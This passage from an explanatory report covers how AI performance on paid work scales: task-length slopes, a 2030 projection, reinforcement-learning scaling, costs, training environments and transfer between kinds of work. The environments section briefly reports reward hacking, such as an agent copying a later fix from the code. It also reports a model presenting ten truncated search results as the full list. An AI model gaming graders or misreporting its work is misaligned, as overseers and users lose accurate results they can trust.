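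Rating mistakes would also flatten the slope, although Mertens and colleagues think this noise is unlikely to bias their results materially. If raters wrongly accepted or rejected 18% of answers, about the error rate implied by graders' disagreements on GDPval, the fall from 50% to 25% that METR's slope predicts would appear in the ratings as a fall to 34%. The survey found 43%, so rating mistakes could explain a fair part of the difference but not most of it. Raters may also miss more mistakes in long tasks because they only read the answer, whereas METR's tests use a program to check whether the software works.

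Other explanations for why METR's slope is steeper than the survey's have little support. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks only changes its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Fitting each model in the survey separately doesn't generally produce steeper curves, and neither does controlling for occupation.

Mertens and colleagues think the type of task may be the most important reason, because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and cover a narrower range of skills. But in their own survey, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is −0.29, close to the average. The subject therefore matters less than what the model has to do and how someone checks it. For example, a written answer to a software question can be good enough despite a small error that might stop a program from running.

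### Evidence from real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks, which also give a rough slope. In October 2026 the rates were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the longer tasks take about twice as long on average, the slope was about −1.5, compared with −2.3 in March. Both slopes are much closer to the one from METR's data than to the one from the workers' ratings, even though these tasks are real, messy work.

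The horizons are much shorter than on METR's tests. By the same rough calculation, agents reached 50% success on research tasks of a little over two hours in October 2026. METR's figures for the best models had been above ten hours since February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than one would expect from METR's chart.

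The case about the level is good, but the evidence on pace is less clear. The research horizon, meaning the length of research task that AI completes 50% of the time, rose from under an hour in March to just over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. That pace is within the range METR has measured over the years. The doubling time could easily be wrong by a couple of months, because it is based on only two groups of tasks and their durations are estimates.

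A kind of work becomes feasible more suddenly when the log-odds of success rise more each year. That yearly gain depends on both the slope and the doubling time. The table shows how long a success rate would take to rise from 10% to 90% if each trend continued.

| Source | Slope per tenfold duration | Yearly gain in log-odds | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' ratings, best models | −0.31 | 0.4 | 11 |
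| METR's data, refitted, 4-month doubling | −1.08 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, 4-month doubling | −2.3 | 2.1 | 2 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | −1.5 to −2.3 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2 to 2.5 |

So even a crashing wave takes about two years to arrive. That is quick for someone choosing a career or training to be an accountant, but it gives a company warning over several model releases. The rising-tide estimate is less certain than it looks, because noisy ratings would also make the yearly gain seem smaller.

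### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

A model with a 50% success rate is usually much more likely to succeed at some tasks than others. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all pairs of a model and a task, 83% had the same result on every attempt. If attempts were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's duration, the figure would be about 60%.

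A new model can therefore go from never completing a particular task to always completing it, while the average over thousands of tasks rises by only a few points. The workers' ratings can't show such jumps because each model answered each scenario only once. Mertens and colleagues infer from the smooth average that individual workers are less likely to be caught by surprise. That inference is stronger for people with varied work than for someone who does the same narrow task all day.

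Most jobs have some variety even within one task, though. An assistant at the furniture supplier writes quotations for regular clients, public tenders and customers who change their orders. A model would probably learn to write these kinds of quotation at different times, so the share it gets right could still rise gradually. The change would be more abrupt at a firm whose quotations all follow the same template.

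### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will complete most text-based tasks of the kind they tested with success rates of 88% to 97%, depending on task duration. Success here means the work meets the minimum requirements without edits. The projected rates are 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better work.

The projection adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success each year. In the second quarter of 2024, the fitted success rate was 67% on 6-minute tasks, 57% on tasks of median length and 44% on tasks of about 120 hours. By the start of 2030, these rates would rise to roughly 96%, 93% and 89%.

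The trend is based on only 20 models released over about five quarters. The published confidence bands reflect uncertainty about the size of the yearly gain, but not the possibility that it will change. Mertens and colleagues treat the projection as an upper bound, because the growth of training compute may become too expensive and progress in algorithms and hardware may slow. If the yearly gain halved from late 2026, the success rate on the median task would reach about 88% by 2030 instead of 93%, which means about 12 failures in 100 instead of 7.

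Progress may also be faster than the trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. If success on office tasks sped up by the same factor, the median task would reach 93% around the start of 2028. But benchmark scores don't translate directly into work a manager would accept, and the finding covers only one company. Outsiders also can't easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, the finding makes it risky to call a trend that ends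 in August 2025 an "upper bound".

The S-curve in the projection also has a ceiling of 100%. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with a different curve, but it has the same ceiling. The real ceiling may be lower, because experienced people sometimes reject good work. If raters turned down 10% of flawless answers, no model could score above 90%. All the answers in the survey came from AI models, so we can't tell from it how often raters would accept a competent colleague's work, which would be the natural standard for mastery.

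High success rates on these tasks also wouldn't mean that companies had automated them. In the survey, the model starts with all the information it needs, but in practice someone has to collect that information and connect the model to the company's systems, which can be expensive. Mertens and colleagues leave out these costs, along with legal restrictions.

Repeating the survey with newer models would test the projection well before 2030. If the published trend continues, the best models of late 2026 should have a success rate of about 79% on the median task.

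## How does performance grow with reinforcement learning?

When a model practises one kind of task, its success rate usually climbs quickly and then levels off, often well below 100%. The largest open study of this is by Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, including 100,000 on a single run. In most runs, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that it never practised, and Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the results:

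$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

As before, $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at the halfway point and $B$ the steepness.

Suppose an assistant at the furniture supplier starts with a 20% success rate on quotations, and its curve has a ceiling of 60% and $B = 1$. Its success rate is 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 56% at ten times that compute, and just under 60% at a hundred times. The manager would still send back four quotations in ten, however long the assistant practised.

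The extra compute needed to improve performance depends heavily on $B$. Going from 10% to 90% of the eventual gain takes 81 times the compute if $B$ is 1, but only 9 times if $B$ is 2, which is about the value for Khatri and colleagues' best method.

The S-curve gave better forecasts than a power law. When fitted to data from the longest run up to 50,000 GPU-hours, the S-curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted 100%. Starting the fit a little later in the run lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but didn't change the S-curve's.

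These fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when success rises fast and almost in a straight line. The study is therefore better evidence for the flattening at the top of the S-curve than for a slow start. Khatri and colleagues also checked their forecasts at only two to three times the compute used for fitting, far less than the tenfold and hundredfold increases that people argue about.

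### What raises the ceiling

The performance ceiling is specific to a particular combination of model, data and training method. Khatri and colleagues changed one thing at a time to see whether each change affected the ceiling or only how fast performance approached it.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer update rule (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | Faster |
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | 61% instead of 52% | No clear gain |
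| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Much larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | Much higher | Passes the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Updating the model while it is still writing other attempts | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the scores | About the same | About the same |
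| More attempts at fewer problems, with the same total | About the same | About the same |

Numerical precision can limit how good a model gets at mathematics. The chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, and small errors in it distort what the model learns. The update rule also matters, because rules differ in how they treat tokens whose probability has shifted since the model generated the attempt. DAPO drops a token from the update once the shift is too large, whereas CISPO keeps the token but limits its weight.

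Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they named ScaleRL, which reached a ceiling of 61%, higher than those of four other published recipes. They then undid one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these runs had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Even the precision fix, which had added nine points in the earlier trial, made little difference to the small model once the rest of the recipe was in place. They kept it because the larger model did better with it. So there is no fixed list of choices that raise the ceiling, and a good recipe can apparently make up for one weak part.

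Short trials can also mislead a developer, because small batches and short attempts look better early on and fall behind later. A company that tested two methods for a few days and kept the leader could end up with the one whose performance levels off at a lower point.

The study mainly used mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and the model works alone in one continuous text. In one run the model was trained on mathematics and programming together, and performance in each subject followed its own predictable curve. Khatri and colleagues left the study of agents to future work.

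### Bigger models, and a choice of curves

Tan and colleagues studied how the size of the model affects practice. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and fitted the failure rate $L$ with a power law:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ sets the general level of failure, and $k(N)$ determines how fast failures fall as compute grows. If $k$ were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the failure rate by about a fifth, for example from 50% to 40%. Bigger models have a higher $k$, but the gains diminish with size, and $k$ reaches half its maximum at $N_0$ parameters and 90% at $9N_0$.

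In the experiments, the advantage of larger models began to shrink beyond 32 billion parameters. With a small compute budget, the 32-billion model even beat the 72-billion one, because each step took less compute and it could complete more of them. The formula, fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, predicted the 72-billion model's progress well. The same form also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, but after the same practice the largest Llama solved only about 50% of the test problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen, which is nearly the same size.

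Tan and colleagues' formula has no ceiling below 100%, which implies that failures would disappear with enough compute. Khatri and colleagues tried a power law, and the same kind of forecast turned out wrong. The two studies are compatible if a power law fits the steep part of the curve, where Tan and colleagues took most of their measurements, but not the part above it.

Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model that practised only mathematics stayed close to the straight line. The other model practised the same 48,000 mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems and levelled off as the S-curve predicted. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be partly luck. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics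 but much less reliable for programming and planning.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest why such different formulas fit. In their simplified model, an AI system picks a strategy and then carries it out, and practice makes it pick strategies that work more often. They show mathematically that both formulas closely match this process over a limited range.

Some evidence suggests that real models change in this way. Cheng and colleagues sorted attempts at 240 questions by strategy and found that the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after practice. About 13% of the attempts after practice used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in its 16 attempts at the same question. But a strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would probably not appear in 16 attempts, so these strategies weren't necessarily new.

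Practice also tended to raise success on a single attempt at a mathematics problem while lowering the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. This is usually worthwhile for paid work, since a manager wants one correct quotation rather than a thousand that include a correct one. The finding also suggests a reason for the ceiling. If practice mostly makes a model choose better among things it can already do, the gains will run out when there are few good options left that it doesn't already favor.

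### Agents and office work

There is less evidence on agents, and it is newer. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), success rates rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of practice over many thousands of steps. These gains were in competition mathematics, programming problems and SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported a similar straight-line trend on tasks its model had practised, and smooth progress on tasks it hadn't.

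These results suggest that practice can keep improving performance for a long time in software work too. But a developer is more likely to publish a training run that went well than one that collapsed. Meta also measures practice in steps, and a step uses more compute if the model learns to work longer on each task. Some of the tests leave little room for further gains. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, so more practice can raise that score by at most three points.

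The study closest to office work, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), used imitation instead of RL. It had a language model build 64 simulated apps for purposes such as shopping, finance and messaging, and generated 458,752 tasks, each with a database and a program to check whether the agent had done the job. These tasks would have served as training environments for RL, but running RL for every experiment was too expensive, so the study trained 849 models to imitate successful attempts by another model, GLM-5.2.

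The resulting formula predicted scores on separate tests of tool use at up to 16 times the compute used for fitting. Its average error was about 0.03 on a normalised score, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. As the budget grew, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks for the same tools. If RL works in the same way, which the study didn't test, the supplier's assistant would gain more from practising with many price lists and ordering systems than from thousands of extra quotations with one price list.

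Progress may also be easier to predict with a different measure of success. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, not language models, on two video games. Average game scores didn't follow a predictable trend, but Elo ratings based on how often one agent outscored another on the same version of the game did. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in one game and 224 in the other, and the researchers could use this trend to forecast ratings at up to 100 times the compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would win about 80% of their comparisons.

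Comparisons between models' deliverables, as in GDPval-AA, might therefore show steadier progress than success rates do. A manager still couldn't tell from them when the work becomes good enough to send. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment has a scaling law. In one of the games, the best model size didn't always increase with the budget, which they link to a known problem in RL where learning one skill interferes with learning another.

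### Practice compared with longer reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer also improves results, and appears to take much less extra compute than more RL training. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On competition mathematics, 100 times the inference compute raised the success rate from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

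Longer reasoning raises the log-odds of success by about 2.8 and practice raises them by about 1.4, so practice needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement. Ten times the practice therefore improves performance about as much as three times the reasoning, and going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

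The two kinds of compute also work together. Ord argues that most of the initial gain from reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. Practice improved performance modestly at a fixed length and taught the model to use the extra length well.

Practice can still be cheaper, because a developer pays for it once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. How much cheaper depends on the size of the starting RL budget, and public information about those budgets is incomplete.

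| Date | Model | What its developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1-Zero | RL used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | More than ten times the RL compute of o1, with no share given |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | A chart that suggests RL used about as much compute as pretraining |
| April 2026 | Meta Muse Spark | Progress by RL step, with no share given |

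In October 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close. If so, RL grew from a negligible share of training compute to as much as half in about a year.

The next table shows what a further tenfold increase in RL would cost from different starting points. The last column uses Ord's rule that tripling the amount of reasoning is an alternative to this increase, and assumes that doing so triples the cost of running the model.

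| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | Total training cost after ten times the RL | RL is cheaper if running the model would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times as much | 0.05 pretraining runs |
| 3.75% | 1.3 times | 0.17 pretraining runs |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 0.45 pretraining runs |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 4.5 pretraining runs |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 45 pretraining runs |

At 1%, the extra practice is almost free, so the early gains were cheap. At 100%, it makes sense only for a model with many users, though the most popular models may well qualify. Another tenfold increase after that would be hard for anyone to justify. Ord therefore expected perhaps one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5.

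He also estimates that an improvement as large as the one from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would take about a million times the RL compute. This estimate multiplies several rough conversions, so the true figure could be very different. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, such an improvement would still be very expensive now that RL has become a large part of the budget.

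The bargain was also never available to companies that take a finished model and train it on their own work. They pay for the practice but not the pretraining, so even their first tenfold increase in practice multiplies their training cost by ten.

### One bit per attempt

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a possible explanation for the poor returns. In pretraining, a model receives the correct token after each prediction, which Ord estimates provides up to 16 bits of information per token at first and about 3 bits for most of the training. In RL with a pass/fail score, the model may generate 10,000 tokens before it receives the score, which provides at most one bit. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, the attempt could run to a million tokens.

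In Khatri and colleagues' basic set-up, each update uses 768 attempts, so the scores contain at most 768 bits. If every attempt ran to 14,000 tokens, the model would write almost 11 million tokens to get those scores. At 3 bits per token, the same amount of pretraining text would provide about 32 million bits.

An attempt provides a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 10% it provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% or 99% only 0.08. This helps to explain why improvement from practice slows down at both ends of the S-curve. A model that already gets 99 quotations in 100 right learns very little from each further attempt, which makes mastery slow to reach.

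However, the number of bits is an upper limit on what a model can learn, and Ord warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. Some bits are far more useful than others. If the supplier's assistant sometimes applies the discount to delivery and sometimes doesn't, it could learn which is right from a single bit, and that would improve every later quotation. Learning 2,000 prices by trial and error would be hopeless, but the assistant doesn't need to, because the price list is in the folder. Cheng and colleagues' account of practice as a choice between existing strategies fits this well, since such choices need few bits.

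More detailed scores can also help. A rubric with 16 yes-or-no criteria contains up to 16 bits, although an algorithm given only the total gets at most about four. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few extra bits per attempt.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but questions the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the compute numbers from its o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Better training methods can also make the curve much steeper. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of an older method. If the same were true of the largest models, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to about 100-fold. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows that the figure is uncertain but doesn't provide a better one.

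Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a little over five in a year. A job that costs $50,000 in computation when a model first manages it could cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later.

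Falling prices are a good reason to doubt that long reasoning will keep AI work expensive. They are less helpful for explaining how developers will get the next improvement, because they apply to abilities that some model already has. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to copy larger ones tend to be more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

Another objection is that a model doesn't have to repeat long reasoning every time it is used, because the reasoning can become training data. A developer can have a model reason at length about each problem, keep the attempts that a verifier accepts, and train the same model or a smaller one to imitate them. The model then learns from every token instead of from one bit at the end of the attempt. In Szot and colleagues' experiment, each successful attempt supplied on average about 1,600 tokens of reasoning and actions to imitate.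 The method requires a reliable verifier and a model that can already solve the problem given enough time, so it can more easily spread an existing ability to other models, or reduce the computation that ability requires, than create a new one.

Reinforcement learning can also shorten a model's reasoning, so more of it doesn't always mean that the model costs users more. During Muse Spark's training, Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized thinking time. On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

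AI performance on paid work kept improving after Ord's essay, as later scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement came from RL. Meta, for instance, also improved its pretraining enough to match its previous model with less than a tenth of the compute.

The straight lines from Microsoft and Meta don't settle the dispute either, because Ord also expected each tenfold increase in practice to keep bringing a similar gain. He objected to how much compute each gain takes. Outsiders would need the same curves plotted against actual compute to check that.

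## Does practice on one kind of work carry over to another?

Most reinforcement learning curves show performance on the kind of task that the model practised. A developer that wants to sell AI for many kinds of work needs to know whether practice on some of them improves performance on the others. Suppose each of the 6,648 kinds of task in Mertens and colleagues' survey needed 1,000 practice tasks, and each practice task cost $1,000 to write and $2,400 in computation to use. The total would be about $23 billion. If practice on 50 kinds of task were enough to teach the rest, the total would be $170 million.

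Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computation for research and development at about $19 billion. So a few companies could perhaps afford the larger sum, but they would have to pay part of it again whenever an occupation's software or rules changed.

### What an environment contains

A simple training environment for office work might be a copy of Excel. In one task, the model could have to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader would compare the result with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

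*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate environment that Surge AI, a seller of training data, built around a fictional online shop for computer parts. The agent works in customer support, with 23 tools for actions such as searching orders and processing returns, and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, products, warranties and company policies. In one task, it has to notice that a customer's computer case doesn't fit the motherboard, recommend another and work out the new total.

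Experts write a rubric for each task, with criteria such as whether the answer points out that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met. During training the agent makes 16 attempts at each task, each in its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one attempt doesn't change the records in another.

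The environment is also awkward in some of the ways real software is. Its search tool returns at most 10 results and doesn't indicate that there may be more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all November orders for a product, it got 10, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

Environments for law, consulting and banking rely more on documents. *APEX-Agents* (2026) sets its 480 tasks in 33 simulated workplaces, or "worlds", which spreads the cost of each one over about 15 tasks.

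Faults in an environment can distort the results. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a PowerPoint tool that gave an empty reply even when an edit had worked, and a PDF reader that garbled tables with several columns. Fixing these and other faults raised a model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% before any training. If Mercor had trained the model before fixing them, the model would have spent some of its practice learning to work around them.

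The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the job. For instance, a programming agent might look up later versions of the code and copy the fix. Building a grader that resists this takes many rounds of testing.

### Who builds them, and for how much

Start-ups, established data companies such as Mercor and Surge AI, and the AI developers' own teams build environments. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent. Developers can reuse these copies for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack.

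Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, and a few difficult programming tasks may cost $20,000. A developer pays four to five times as much if it wants to be the only customer. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost of training on a task. With 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, a task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize builds environments, so it benefits if customers conclude that cheap tasks waste money. A developer that runs its own model may pay well under $15 per million tokens. But even at a third of that price, the computation for five runs would cost $800, about as much as buying a typical task.

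### From office work to other work

Surge AI and Mercor have both trained open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own tasks and tested them on other organisations' benchmarks. Surge AI trained on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*). A model called AC-Small was trained on almost 2,000 of Mercor's tasks in law, consulting and banking, and Robinson tested it on other work (2026, *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*).

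All three experiments below used Toolathlon, a test with 108 tasks across 32 applications. One also used SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can make changes to real software.

| Practised work | Practice tasks | Success on new tasks of the same kind | Success on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support (Surge AI) | 1,000 | 25.4% → 36.8% | Toolathlon 18.8% → 25.6%; another retailer's support 68.7% → 76.1% |
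| Mixed office work (Surge AI) | 363 | 10.0% → 27.5% | Toolathlon 22.2% → 31.8%; SWE-Bench Pro 20.5% → 26.3% |
| Law, consulting and banking (Mercor, AC-Small) | almost 2,000 | 17th → 4th place on APEX-Agents | Toolathlon 26.5% → 34.6%; GDPval 55.0% → 62.7% |

The companies that sell the environments ran all of these tests, and they have little reason to publish an experiment in which nothing carried over. Still, the gains are large enough to take seriously, especially where a model that had practised only office tasks improved at software work.

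The amount of improvement that carries over to other kinds of work varies a good deal. The customer support model gained about 0.54 in log-odds of success on its own kind of work and an average of 0.45 on four outside tests, so most of its improvement was general. The model that practised mixed office work gained 1.23 on its own kind of work but an average of only 0.26 on five outside tests. The 1.23 is imprecise because it is based on only 40 tasks, on which successes rose from 4 to 11.

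Some of the gains on outside benchmarks may have other causes. The model that practiced mixed office work was first trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. Reinforcement learning came afterward, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. The practice tasks also used some of the same tools as Toolathlon. The GDPval result comes from a single run.

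Mercor has also tested whether practice carries over to different agent software. In its September experiment, a model with 397 billion parameters practised on 1,928 tasks, and its score on APEX-Agents rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. The model kept most of that improvement when the team replaced its training tools with OpenCode, an agent program that works through code and files. It also did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. If the furniture supplier bought a new ordering system, an assistant that had practised with the old one would probably not have to start again.

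### Habits and knowledge

The models seem to have mostly learned better working habits. After practicing office tasks, Surge AI's model ran a formal test of its own code in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 38%, although none of the practice tasks involved software engineering.

AC-Small improved at medical questions without practising any. In one task, both the original and the trained model chose the right categories of diagnostic tests, but the original left out some of the veins to scan and recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies. On the same benchmark, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original in finance, which was close to work it had practised, though the drop was within the margin of error. If practice had mainly taught professional knowledge, finance scores would probably have risen more than medical scores.

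A model that works slightly more carefully can do much better on tasks with many requirements. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a model that practised on 1,700 programming tasks. Before this practice, half of its failed attempts on a separate test of adding features to software passed at least 86% of the checks for the new feature. The model could already do most of the work, but it missed a requirement or tested only the cases its code already handled. After practice, its score on this test rose from 31% to 43%. It also completed 5 of 20 very large software projects, up from 1, although no practice task was nearly as long.

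More careful work can also take more computation. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AC-Small uses about 2 million tokens per task, four times as many as the original model. Its final answers are three times as long. A rubric gives credit for each correct detail, which favors longer answers, though a busy client might not prefer them. Length can't explain all of the improvement, because the original model often replied only that it couldn't find the right files.

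A habit of checking totals would help an assistant with quotations, invoices and budgets, but it wouldn't help it identify which fire safety standard applies to office chairs. Once a model has learned to check its work in one environment, a second environment that trains the same habit will probably help less.

### Smaller gains in independent tests

Researchers who don't sell environments have found much less transfer, though with smaller models and less realistic tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five environments (a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world) and tested them in all five. For a model with 7 billion parameters, practice raised success by an average of 41 points in the practised environment and 3 points in the others.

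Practice in one environment sometimes hurt performance in another. For example, practice in the grid world cut success in the web shop from 29% to 10%. Skills carried over much better within the same environment. A model that practised only easy shopping tasks went from 17% to 78% on hard ones.

Meta's researchers saw a similar problem in early trials, where scores in unfamiliar environments fell as practice continued. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) then looked for features of an environment that prevent this decline. Practice on a box-pushing puzzle prepared a model for a simulated science laboratory better than practice in a household simulator did, even though household and laboratory tasks involve similar actions. Skills transferred better from environments that gave the model more information to sort through and required longer plans. Adding irrelevant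 details to what the model saw also improved transfer.

Liu and colleagues therefore think realism isn't a primary factor, while Mehta and colleagues credit realism for much of the transfer from their computer shop. Neither position has much evidence, because Liu and colleagues compared only four environments and Mehta and colleagues didn't test a less realistic version of the shop. The two explanations may also overlap, because a realistic office contains many irrelevant files.

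The sellers' results on carry-over are fairly close to the academic ones. Surge AI's two office-trained models gained about 5 points on average in outside tests, not much more than the 3 points in Xi and colleagues' experiment. But the gain on practised work was several times larger in the simple environments. Similarity between the practised work and the test probably matters too. Toolathlon and the computer shop both require an agent to search records and follow instructions, whereas a grid world and a web shop have very little in common. The sellers' models were also far larger, with 122 billion parameters or more, and may have had more general skill for practice to bring out.

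### How many tasks, and of what kind?

Practice on a few hundred tasks can noticeably improve a model's performance. In January 2026, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson reported in *Expert data drives model performance* that training on 874 tasks in 50 worlds nearly doubled a model's success rate on APEX-Agents, from 3.8%. They described the progress during training as nearly linear and expected more data to keep helping. Their next model, AC-Small, practised on about twice as many tasks and did much better, but it also started from a newer base model, so we can't tell from the two results how much the extra tasks helped.

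None of these models came close to mastery. The 27.3% in Mercor's September experiment still means failure on nearly three tasks in four.

Variety seems to matter more than quantity, as Szot and colleagues found for imitation. Xi and colleagues got consistently strong results when a model practised in several environments at once. When it practised in them one after another, it forgot little of what it had already learned. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that tasks should draw on shared skills, so a random assortment of tasks may be less useful than a set of related ones.

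How well practice carries over also depends on the subject, but the evidence on mathematics conflicts. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that practice in mathematics, programming and science carries over well because pretraining text contains a lot of them. It finds that practice in subjects with less text, such as abstract logic, brings little benefit elsewhere. But the founder of an environment start-up told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking.

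Difficulty has to suit the model. With eight attempts at a task that the model completes 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight get the same pass/fail score and teach it nothing:

$$0.05^{8} + 0.95^{8} \approx 0.66$$

With 64 attempts the figure falls to about 4%, but the group takes eight times as much compute. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested a mix of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks at 0% may become learnable as the model improves. Once a task's success rate reaches about 70%, a developer might replace it with a harder one.

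Partial credit lets a developer use harder tasks. In Surge AI's programming experiment, an attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks for a new feature scored 0.25. An attempt that passed all 12 but broke something that had worked before scored zero. Without that rule, a model could learn to break old functions while adding new ones. A revised price quotation would have the same problem if it added the delivery date the client asked for but accidentally changed an agreed price.

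Training may not require expert-written tasks. *WorkGenesis* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to imitate successful attempts in generated workplaces, which raised its success rate on a version of APEX-Agents from 13.4% to 25.2%. Mercor got a gain of about the same size from reinforcement learning on expert-written tasks. *AgentMercury* (2026) found that reinforcement learning in generated business environments also improved results in seven of eight enterprise domains. If such results hold up, training models for many occupations could cost much less than the $1,000 per task assumed above.

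### New abilities or fewer slips?

A model that succeeds on 5% of single tries at a task succeeds at least once in 64 independent tries 96% of the time:

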